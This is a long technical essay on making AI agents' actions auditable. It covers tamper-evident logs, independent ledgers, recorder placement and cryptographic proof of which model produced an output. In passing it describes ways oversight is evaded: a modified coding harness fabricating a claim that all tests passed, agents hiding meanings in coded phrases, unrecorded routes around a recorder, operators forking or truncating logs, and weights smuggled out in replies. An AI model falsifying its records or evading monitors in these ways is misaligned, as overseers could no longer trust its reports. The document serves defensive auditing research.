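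Forward security limits what an intruder can do after truncating a log, but it doesn't prevent the truncation. An intruder who cuts a log back from entry 1,000 to entry 900 can't add a valid entry 901, because the machine has erased the key for it. The log then seems to end at entry 900, and only someone who knows the machine kept running would find that suspicious.

A checkpoint held elsewhere reveals whether any of the records it covers have been removed. With the halo-record package, an outside witness stores the count of records and the latest hash. If the witness has a count of 500 and the operator presents 480 records, 20 are missing. Entries written after the last checkpoint are unprotected, so the interval between checkpoints limits how many an operator can remove unnoticed. At one event per second, a checkpoint every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of entries unprotected. An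 operator can extend that period by delaying the next checkpoint, so somebody has to watch for late ones.

### Showing different logs to different readers

An operator can also keep two logs. The regulator receives the one in which a person refused the salary email, and the client receives the one in which the same person approved it. Each log has its own valid chain, root and signatures, so neither reader can find anything wrong in the log they received. Cryptographers call this a split view, a fork or equivocation.

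The two readers can discover the fork by comparing checkpoints. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* (Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2019) explains that their checkpoints will differ forever after a fork. Every later root depends on the entry where the logs first differed, so the operator can't merge the two versions again, and a single comparison will reveal the fork even months later. Readers who don't know each other can instead rely on one public place where the operator must post every checkpoint.

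In the experiment by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the hash chain and the Merkle trees detected none of the ten forks, while comparison with roots published on a blockchain detected all ten. The comparison was bound to detect them because a forked log must have a different root. The failure of the hash chain is more informative, because many products for agents offer only a hash chain.

Certificate Transparency applies these ideas on the largest scale. A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that an encryption key belongs to the website it is connecting to. In 2011 intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued fraudulent certificates. Google engineers responded with a system of public Merkle-tree logs, which became an internet standard in 2013. Since 2018 Chrome has required every newly issued certificate to appear in these logs. Website owners can search them for certificates they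 never requested.

The system works partly because certificates are public and website owners have a strong reason to look for fakes. Even so, Tomescu and colleagues note that owners must download every new certificate to find their own, and estimate that serving 30 million such users would take almost 100 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. An agent's log, by contrast, is usually confidential, and perhaps only one client and one auditor will ever read it. They may never think to compare checkpoints unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

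### Systems for agents in 2026

Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these methods. For each action, it records the tool call the model proposed, any policy check and human approval, what actually ran, and the result, along with the sources, code and delegations involved. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. It chains the entries, groups them into Merkle trees and publishes each tree's root on a blockchain.

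In its developers' own tests, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Sealing a group and preparing its root for publication took about 30 milliseconds, once every 100 events. These times are negligible compared with a tool call that takes seconds. The workload was mostly synthetic, although a replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed a similar pattern.

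At the fees and prices the developers assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They argue that a public blockchain is the only option that doesn't require two disputing firms to agree in advance on whom to trust. They tested no alternatives and concede that a time-stamping authority or a shared transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for firms that can agree.

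*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program for people who run agents on their own computers. It checks each action against the agent's permissions and a budget, then adds it to a Merkle tree in the style of Certificate Transparency. Zhang, who developed PunkGo, reports a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, about 400 actions per second, and an inclusion proof of 448 bytes for 10,000 entries, which matches the expected 14 hashes. The times are longer than those for Agent Flight Recorder partly because they include permission checks and writing to a database. PunkGo also scales poorly because it loads the whole tree to build each proof, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical.

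PunkGo protects the log from the agent but not from anyone with administrator access to the computer, who could stop the program and rebuild the tree. Zhang says detecting forks on a single machine would require publishing roots elsewhere, which PunkGo doesn't yet do. But it can export signed roots in a suitable format, so the owner could send them to a witness.

Halo-record, a simpler tool, is a Python package by Brian Kuan that writes each tool call, model call, data access or approval as one line in a hash-chained file, which anyone can check without a key or an account. Help Net Security gives no figures for its overhead. Kuan told the outlet that vendors adopt such logs because they help close sales, but that his users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. He plans to fund the work by selling a hosted witness service. This would supply a witness independent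 of the vendor, which the free package can't do. A witness run by the vendor gives the vendor's customers no assurance.

### Deleting personal data

Tamper-evident logs are designed to keep everything, but European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. If a hashed entry contains someone's salary or address, deleting that data breaks the hash chain.

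The usual remedy is to put only hashes in the permanent log and keep the content elsewhere. The operator can then delete the content, and the remaining hashes still verify. But a plain hash doesn't hide data that someone can guess. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, few enough for one computer to hash them all and find the match. The logger can prevent this by adding a long random value to the data before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the content. Halo-record keeps a redacted summary beside each hash. It finds the secrets and personal details to remove by matching common patterns, so it can miss unusual ones.

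Encryption offers another way to erase content, because destroying the key makes every copy unreadable. Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own key but derives all the keys in a group from one group key. Deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event, since anyone with the group key can recompute the deleted key. The operator has to destroy or replace the group key without losing the other events. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the law. Whether it does may depend on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining details still point to a person. Zhang suggests a similar scheme but hasn't built it, and adds that a legal duty to keep logs may sometimes override a request for erasure.

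Erasure also gives a dishonest operator an excuse for missing evidence. Once the content of entry 3 is gone, the log proves that an entry existed but not whether it contained "refuse". Crosby and Wallach offer a partial safeguard in which auditors define in advance which events the operator must keep. The operator can then delete the others and prove, from the flags in the tree, that none of the deleted events had to be kept. In one test, Crosby and Wallach kept only the events from a single computer, which removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree.

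### What a matching checkpoint proves

Suppose an independent witness received a root at noon on 1 April, and the operator later hands over a complete log that produces the same root. Unless someone has found two inputs with the same hash, the log's entries existed in this order by that time and have not changed since.

"In this order" means the order in which the recorder wrote the entries. Agents often run several tools at once, and Agent Flight Recorder puts those events in a single sequence and tags the ones that overlapped. "By noon" gives only the latest possible time. The times inside the entries come from the operator's own clock, and an earlier checkpoint can show only that the operator added an entry to the log after that checkpoint. The guarantee doesn't cover entries that were false or missing from the start.

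## Whether a log is complete and true

A hash chain protects whatever entries a harness has written, true or false, so a log can have perfect integrity and still omit events or include ones that never happened.

The 28 false records whose hash chain still verified came from aider, an open-source coding agent that Dai and colleagues had modified. In 14 runs, the modified agent left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, reporting that every test passed.

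Ordinary software also produces incomplete records. SWE-agent, a coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply and saves neither a rejected reply nor the rejection. When Dai and colleagues ran it unmodified with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the records of 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls, and 37 of 412 calls were missing in total. Of these, 21 had arrived several at a time, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two had no known explanation. An auditor looking for attempted violations would want to see refused calls, but nothing in these records indicates that calls are missing. Most harnesses did better. Of 365 unaltered records that the researchers compared with an outside account, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

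A recorder may also save only part of what it observes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a verification company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read them only partly, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the software's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of a truncated reading is correct, and a witness can sign it, but the hash is evidence about only the first part of the page.

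### When records can settle a claim

Zhao works out what an auditor may conclude from incomplete records. A claim that every action of some kind met a policy is CONTRADICTED if the required records establish that one such action broke the policy. It is SUPPORTED if there is evidence that the records captured every such action and each one complied. Otherwise it is UNDECIDABLE, and the auditor names the missing record. This last verdict concerns past actions and could change with one more record, whereas a runtime monitor's "inconclusive" concerns events that haven't happened yet.

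The earlier argument about two Marches with the same log follows from a general lemma. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. If two possible histories would leave identical records, the rule gives both the same verdict. If the claim is true in only one of them, "supported" would be wrong for one history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the other, so a sound rule must answer "undecidable". The lemma is nearly trivial, but it applies to every auditor who works from those records alone, however skilled.

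Zhao derives three further results by constructing a suitable alternative history:

- **Coverage.** If the firm could leave an unapproved email out of its log, and no independent record would have captured it, the auditor can't support the claim that a person approved every email.
- **Completeness.** The omitted email changes none of the entries the firm signed, and none of the checkpoints that outsiders hold for those entries. Everything still verifies. A checkpoint can expose the later removal of an entry, but not the firm's failure to write it.
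- **Authorization.** Keep the emails as they are and suppose that nobody approved one of them. If only the agent's own log records the approval, that log could be the same in both histories. The problem remains if an independent record shows an approval but omits the recipient, when the policy requires a person to approve the recipient too.

Supporting the claim that an agent followed a policy of sending emails only with permission requires an account of every email it sent, but one authenticated exception is enough to refute it. If independent records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of permissions contains none that covers it, then that email broke the policy, whatever else the agent did that month.

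In Zhao's case, the firm's policy P-7 requires prior approval of the recipient and the attachment. The firm claims that all the external emails with attachments its email agent sent in March complied with this policy.

| Email | What the records show | Verdict on this email |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log, the authorization server and the mail gateway agree, and the approval came first | Met the policy |
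| tx-23 | The agent's log and the gateway show the email, but the server has no permission for it | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no permission, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | The gateway shows a delivery from a shared account, but the agent's log has no entry for it and the server has no permission | Undecidable |

The March claim fails because of tx-23 alone. Its missing permission proves a violation only because the server's log was complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued it. For tx-31, the permission may have existed and been lost when the firm moved its storage, so Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should instead report the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault. Even without tx-23, the March claim would be unsupported until the auditor had matched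 every delivery to a permission.

Treating lost logs this way gives a dishonest firm a reason to lose them, since "undecidable" is a better result for the firm than "contradicted". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant evidence. A contract or regulator could settle that by penalising firms for losing logs.

A log entry can also lack the detail needed to check a rule. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows that an agent accessed a database but omits the query and the data returned. They prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, no number of entries can show whether the agent followed the rule. Zhao finds such a gap in a September 2026 draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient,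 so a log could meet that minimum and still not show whether an email complied with P-7.

Zhao assumes that the firm never invents an action. This is plausible for violations, because a firm gains little by logging an improper email it didn't send. It is less plausible for actions that make an agent look careful, such as running tests. Zhao also hasn't tested the method on real records.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

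Dai and colleagues examined real records. They first looked for agent frameworks that keep a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. None of the 16 they audited did. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept only a log written by the software itself. A language model carried out the audit, quoting a file and line for every verdict, and a model from another vendor also found no such record. Human annotators checked part of the audit, but not this property, and the researchers excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

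Their benchmark, Hearsay, tests what readers can learn from a record. It uses 14 short programming tasks. Eight reproduce failures from production systems, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The researchers ran five of the harnesses with Claude Sonnet 5 and again with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran three of those five with GPT-5.5. Each pairing of harness and model attempted every task twice, for 364 runs in all.

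Language models and human volunteers then read the records, without being told which ones the researchers had altered. Each altered copy had one change: a missing item, a rewritten one or an invented one. For the 115 pairs of original and altered records from the Claude runs, the results were:

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
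| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best overall at detecting alterations, but it missed about half of them. Gemini caught more, but only by also flagging two in five unaltered records.

The models understood the record well enough to name the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. The share of citations that each model labelled as resting on more than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the true share.

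The researchers made the alterations subtle on purpose, so clumsier ones might be easier to spot. Newer models may also do better, especially where a false entry conflicts with the rest of the record. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether aider's records were faithful, it doubted all 14 that contained the invented sentence about tests, because no test output accompanied it. Yet when they asked only what had happened, it quoted that sentence as the agent's report all 14 times. Claude was worse at detecting omissions. It doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 unaltered ones, a difference too small to be useful. If an omission leaves no inconsistency in the record, Zhao's lemma applies and a more capable reader couldn't detect it either.

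### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second recorder outside the harness, placed at two points that the harness has to use. Between the harness and the model, it records every request and reply. On the computer where the agent works, it records every process started and every file changed. The researchers call this independent record a ledger.

A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. It flags anything found only in the ledger as a possible omission, and anything found only in the record as a possible fabrication or rewrite. The program needs a few exemptions, because harnesses legitimately add some text and may shorten long outputs. The comparison found all 28 false records that aider wrote, and the researchers also used it to discover SWE-agent's missing calls.

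The comparison flagged 109 of the 115 altered records from the DeepSeek runs and their harness formats. Its false-alarm rate is hard to interpret because the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading the records. The program wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 originals when it used only the exemptions they had named in advance, and one when it used all of them.

The GPT-5.5 runs are a cleaner test because the researchers fixed every rule before the first run. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It correctly reported missing calls in 15 of those unaltered records, all from SWE-agent. Even if the 84 records were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%, and they weren't fully independent because they came from repeated attempts at the same 14 tasks. When the researchers later added the other two harnesses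 under the same rules, the comparison detected 52 of 56 alterations, again without a false alarm.

They also tested the comparison against an attacker. A model that had the rules and the ledger tried to add one fabrication to each of 100 records without being detected. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new text but succeeded in all 35 that repeated something the agent had written, because the program checked only whether the text appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, which limits how often a record can reuse the same passage, caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the test, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

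Recording only the model's traffic can also miss results that were falsified before they reached the model. In a further experiment, the researchers made a harness change failing test results to passing ones. The false results then appeared in both the harness's record and the ledger of model traffic, so the two agreed. The operating system had separately recorded exit codes, which show whether a program reported success or failure. These codes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering. But they show only that a test failed, not what its output contained. A harness that rewrites the details of a run's final output can go undetected by both the exit codes and the ledger, because that output is never sent back to the model.

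### Where to place the recorder

A coding agent's activity passes through a few well-defined points, but other agents also exchange messages and keep notes for later. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose recording at five points:

- model calls, meaning each request to a model and its reply
- tool calls, such as a database query or an outgoing email
- messages between agents
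- writes to memory that an agent may use later
- delegation, when one agent hands a task to another

At each point, a recorder outside the agent's control numbers the events in each channel and links them in a hash chain. Suppose a mail gateway works this way and signs each entry together with its number. The firm later gives an auditor these entries:

```
mail 41   to Chen
mail 42   to Okafor
mail 44   to Chen
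```

The firm can't renumber entry 44 without the gateway's key, so the auditor knows that entry 43 is missing. The gap doesn't reveal what the email contained, but the firm has to explain why the entry is missing. Software can also detect the gap while the system is running, as soon as entry 44 arrives. If the last entry is missing, no gap appears until another email passes through, so the auditor also needs a recent checkpoint.

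The numbering helps only if the recorder counts an event before anyone can remove it. A dishonest gateway could let an email through without recording it and give number 43 to the next one. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder from within a single organisation, so they propose comparing its log with records held elsewhere, such as on the recipient's mail server.

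A gateway can both record actions and refuse forbidden ones. Zhao recommends routing consequential actions through a component that the agent doesn't control, which checks permission before each action takes effect and writes the independent record. For the firm's agent, the gateway would have blocked tx-23 instead of only helping to prove a violation afterwards. Nian and colleagues report that checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a small delay for most tool calls. Nobody has yet tested the HANSARD design as a whole, and its developers leave open whether recording at all five points is practical at production volumes.

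An auditor also has to know what each recorder was supposed to cover. Under HANSARD, the operator publishes a signed list of the channels it records, and any it knows it doesn't record, before the system starts. An investigator can then tell missing evidence from evidence the firm never planned to collect. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a similar requirement for individual records, which should state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it excluded. The record of a truncated web page would then show that the page was cut short, even though its hash was valid.

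### Routes around the recorder

If an agent can send email through an unrecorded connection, the log will have no entry for that email and no gap in its numbering. Zhao's coverage result applies again, because an improper email sent that way would leave every record unchanged. Evidence that a log is complete is therefore only as good as the evidence that every relevant action had to go through the recorder.

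Dai and colleagues enforced this condition for the GPT-5.5 runs by confining each run to an isolated network whose only exit was the recording software. No connection that bypassed the software succeeded in any of the 84 runs. In an earlier isolated test, the confinement unintentionally blocked a harness from downloading a list of model settings. The harness fell back on a much lower limit for reply length, which ended seven runs after one model call each.

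Those were programming tasks in a sandbox, and none lasted more than seven minutes. An agent deployed in a firm may have a browser, several cloud accounts and shared documents that outsiders can read. It could also ask a colleague to forward a file. Closing or recording all these routes is much harder, and it gets harder as the agent is able and permitted to do more. A very capable agent might find routes its operator hadn't considered, so a list of known channels is weaker evidence that its log is complete.

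Agents can also conceal information in recorded messages. Two agents might agree on a code in which an ordinary phrase has a hidden meaning. The log would contain every word of their exchange, with no gaps in the numbering, but an auditor would not know what they had told each other.

### Who controls the recorder

Hearsay uses an outside recorder to protect against a dishonest harness, but it assumes that the operator is honest. An operator who runs both the harness and the recorder could rewrite the ledger to match a false record.

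The company that provides the model may hold another copy of the model's traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316 calls. Those copies also matched, but there was no outside copy to check the remaining calls against. The provider also has no record of what ran on the operator's computer, so it can't confirm the exit codes that exposed the harness that reported falsely.

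This check works only if the operator and the provider are different organisations, because a developer that runs its own model on its own servers holds both copies. To check a very capable system used internally, an outsider would therefore need either a recorder that the developer can't alter or bypass, or records from other organisations that the system's actions affected.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading this independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Logs that the operator can rewrite receive a 1 for evidence, even if the agent can't alter them. Signed records with an outside witness receive a 2. A 3 requires records made inside software whose identity the hardware attests, or a comparable proof. No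 evidence grade shows that the records cover every event, so Ghanem and Al-Bander require the statement of coverage separately.

### An auditor built on the same model

An organisation may use another AI agent to check the two accounts for problems. If both agents use the same model, they may have the same blind spots. For example, if a malicious instruction in a document misleads one agent, it may also mislead the other.

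Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the effect with a method that engineers use for backup components that fail together. Their example is an agent that checks invoices and a second agent that audits its work. Let $p$ be the probability that either one misses a given fault, $\gamma$ the probability that both miss it for a shared reason, and $q$ the probability that each misses it independently when no shared reason applies:

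$$p = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q, \qquad \Pr[\text{both miss}] = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q^2$$

If an agent and its auditor each miss 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a shared cause, then the shared miss rate $\gamma$ is 0.09 and the independent miss rate $q$ is about 0.011. Both miss the same fault about 9.01% of the time, so the auditor catches only 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. If the firm's internal team reports 60% of what the auditor finds, it reports 5.9% of the faults the agent missed. Adding more auditors that use the same model can't reduce the share of faults that everyone misses below 9%.

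When the auditor is a model from a different vendor, the assumed share of common misses falls to 46%, and the auditor catches 50.9% of what the first agent missed. The 46% comes from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent judges. Those judges rated generated text and didn't audit agents, so the figure may not apply to auditing.

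All of these percentages are calculated from assumed values. Across the range of values tested, the 5.9% figure varied from 2.0% to 15.7%. The same calculation gives zero for two other kinds of fault, an operator rewriting the log and covert coordination between the agents, because of the assumption that an auditor can't detect either from logs the operator can alter. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, since AI models from one family do tend to make similar mistakes.

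Dai and colleagues' comparison avoids much of this problem because an ordinary program matches the entries. The program shares no model with the agent and can't be persuaded by text in the log. It can still share a faulty data connection with the agent, so that both accounts are cut off at the same size limit. It also can't judge what a message means, so checking whether an email disclosed confidential information still requires a person or a model.

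### The privacy cost

An independent record creates another copy of whatever the agent handled. The ledger in Hearsay contains every request to the model and every reply, which in a real firm could include customer files, salaries and private correspondence. Hearsay avoided this problem by using synthetic tasks and public code. Comparing the record with the provider's copies also requires the provider to keep those copies.

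Zhao recommends that the independent record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on who can access it and how long the firm keeps it. To check policy P-7, the gateway needs the sender, recipient, time and attachment fingerprint, but not the text of the email. This protects the people involved and still lets an auditor count the emails and match them to permissions. However, the auditor couldn't use this record to find a fabricated sentence in the agent's account of its work, because that requires the original text. The fields also have to be chosen before anyone knows what a later dispute will be about.

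Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping hashes for years but deleting the content sooner, and disclosing content only through a legal process. A gap in the numbering would then still be visible long after the event. But if a dispute begins after the firm has deleted the content, the hashes can only authenticate a copy that someone else has kept.

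## Proving which model and computation produced a record

An email agent's log can be intact and complete and still contain the wrong model name. A field such as "model: M" records the model the harness requested, but the provider may have run a cheaper one, or an intruder on its server may have altered the replies.

Such changes are hard to notice from outside. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61–72% on coarse statistics about tool calls. Anthropic disclosed a bug that had degraded its models' replies for weeks before anyone detected it. Knowing which model is running also matters for safety, because a test result applies only to the model the evaluators tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of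 a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

The claim to prove has the form

$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where $W$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and $y$ is the output. The input $x$ has to include everything the model received, such as a hidden system prompt and the results of earlier tool calls. The seed $r$ determines any random choices. The provider first publishes a commitment to $W$, for example the root of a Merkle tree built over the weights, so that it can't swap them later. An auditor can then repeat the computation, check a mathematical proof of it, or rely on a chip that reports which software it is running.

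An agent's run contains many model calls, each with its own $x$ and $y$. All three methods take the logged tool results as given, so they can't detect a harness that gave the model false results.

### Running the computation again

Re-execution has four steps:

1. The provider commits to the weights and gives the auditor a copy.
2. The provider logs the input, settings, seed and output of each call, and an outside party holds a checkpoint of the log.
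3. The auditor picks entries at random.
4. The auditor runs those calls on a trusted machine and compares the results with the log.

The checkpoint has to come before the auditor chooses entries, or the provider could correct just the ones the auditor wants to see. The auditor also needs access to the weights, which developers of closed models guard closely. But the check takes less computing time than generating the reply, because the auditor can feed the finished reply through the model in one pass instead of generating it token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of such a pass at three to five times that of generation.

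The comparison is difficult because running a model twice on the same input often gives different results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, because it rounds each sum back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. On a GPU, the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

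The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt through a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and produced 80 different replies. Special software can keep the order of addition constant and remove much of this variation, but only if the auditor uses the same hardware and software as the provider. Otherwise the auditor has to allow for some differences while still detecting real substitutions.

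*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal numbers instead of its words. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs these least, and stores them in 258 bytes. The auditor runs the logged text through the model and compares the resulting values with the stored ones. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

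Honest re-runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 exponent mismatches. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125. With a limit of 38 mismatches, Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes. But they chose that limit after examining the honest re-runs, so the lack of false alarms is not an independent result. The wide gap between honest runs and altered prompts is better evidence. They expect small fine-tunes and minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect.

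A more serious weakness for audit trails is that a matching fingerprint shows that the model computes those values when it reads the text, not that it wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could run any text through the real model and save a valid fingerprint. A firm could do this with an invented output in its agent's log.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, addresses this by fixing the randomness. A model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. Many servers add random noise $g_i$, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, $T$, and pick the token with the highest total:

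$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

The noise comes from the seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce it exactly. If the provider was honest, only rounding can make the auditor's choice of token differ from the logged one. The auditor measures how far the logged token's total falls below the total for the auditor's own choice. If the auditor's top token totals 14.20, rounding is a plausible explanation for a logged token that totals 14.19, but not for one that totals 9.

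In tests on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether the provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, which saves money. Subtler compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model still produces most of the same tokens.

Mixed hardware makes the method less sensitive. When the honest runs came from several kinds of GPU, the basic version of the method couldn't reliably detect a small change in temperature in the 30-billion-parameter model. One software package used for honest runs also differed from the others about as much as a compressed version did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main results for that model. The auditor and provider therefore have to agree in advance which implementations count as the same model. Someone other than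 the provider should set the seed, because the provider could otherwise try different seeds until the model wrote the reply the provider wanted.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to detect an intruder who smuggles stolen weights out of a server by hiding them in ordinary replies. The intruder can hide little data this way when the seed determines almost every token. But replay can't expose a code that the model itself uses, because the model would write the same coded words on the auditor's machine.

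### How many records to check

Re-running every call would be expensive, so an auditor usually takes a sample. If a share $f$ of the records is false and the auditor checks $n$ of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

| Share of records that are false | Random checks | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
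| 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 95% |

If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records are false. Random checks are useful against a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, since the provider has to do so often to save much money, but they would almost certainly miss one falsified record among a million. An auditor can do better by re-running every call that led to a consequential action, such as sending an email, and sampling the rest.

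The formula assumes that a check always detects a false record. If checks detect only half of them, the chance that 300 checks find a fault affecting 1% of records falls from 95% to 78%.

Sampling can also work inside a single computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree and then reveals those along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof by zkLLM, an earlier cryptographic system, took 388 seconds. The sampling method is faster but less certain, because a provider that changed only a few values might escape a check of one path.

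### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can convince an auditor who has neither the weights nor a large computer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main components, which fit together as follows:

1. Commitment: the provider publishes a short fingerprint of the weights.
2. Circuit: the provider rewrites the model as equations over whole numbers. A matrix multiplication becomes many multiplications and additions, and a more complicated function becomes a table of allowed inputs and outputs.
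3. Proof: for a given $x$ and $y$, the provider computes every intermediate value and generates a proof that all the equations hold.
4. Check: the auditor runs a program on the commitment, $x$, $y$ and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects.

Most of a model's work consists of adding up long lists of products. A technique called sumcheck lets the auditor confirm a total without adding up the list. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. Both sides treat the numbers as the values of a function at four points:

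$$g(0,0)=3,\quad g(0,1)=1,\quad g(1,0)=4,\quad g(1,1)=2$$

The formula $g(x,y) = 3 + x - 2y$ gives all four values, and it also gives values at other points. The check then runs like this:

1. The provider sends the line $s(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 4 + 2x$. The auditor confirms that $s(0) + s(1) = 4 + 6 = 10$.
2. The auditor picks a random $x$, say 5. Since $s(5) = 14$, the provider now has to show that $g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 14$.
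3. The provider sends the line $g(5,y) = 8 - 2y$. The auditor confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to $8 + 6 = 14$.
4. The auditor picks a random $y$, say 7, where the line gives $-6$. The provider opens the commitment at that point, which also gives $-6$, and the auditor accepts.

A provider that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false line in step 1, such as $4 + 3x$. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random $x$ almost always leaves the provider with another false claim to defend. The same happens in step 3, and the final value then conflicts with the commitment.

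Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Real systems calculate modulo a prime number, so values wrap round like the hours on a clock, and they draw the random values from an enormous set. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a set with about $2^{124}$ members. The provider can derive these values by hashing the proof so far, so the auditor doesn't have to take part in generating the proof. Further masking can keep the proof from revealing anything about the weights.

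### What the proofs cost

Proving a computation takes far longer than running it, because the provider has to account for every intermediate value in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips weren't designed for. For a model with 32 billion parameters and an input of 16,384 tokens, Solberg counts about 600 billion values that the provider has to commit to.

Proving has nevertheless become much faster since zkLLM appeared in 2024. Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with academic and industry collaborators, on 2 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model FlashProve uses. At its reported speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

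| System | Model | Tokens per second | Proof size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | one A100 GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | one H100 GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | 135 MiB | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | 19 MB | one H100 GPU |

All of these figures come from the developers, who used different hardware, models and security levels, so they indicate the scale of the overhead but can't be used to rank the systems. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable, a start-up, labels its benchmarks alpha results, and Infobae reports that the company hasn't published its code.

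Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as an ordinary server running the same model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own version of the model. Solberg prices this at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Checking either system's proof takes roughly 20 seconds on an ordinary processor.

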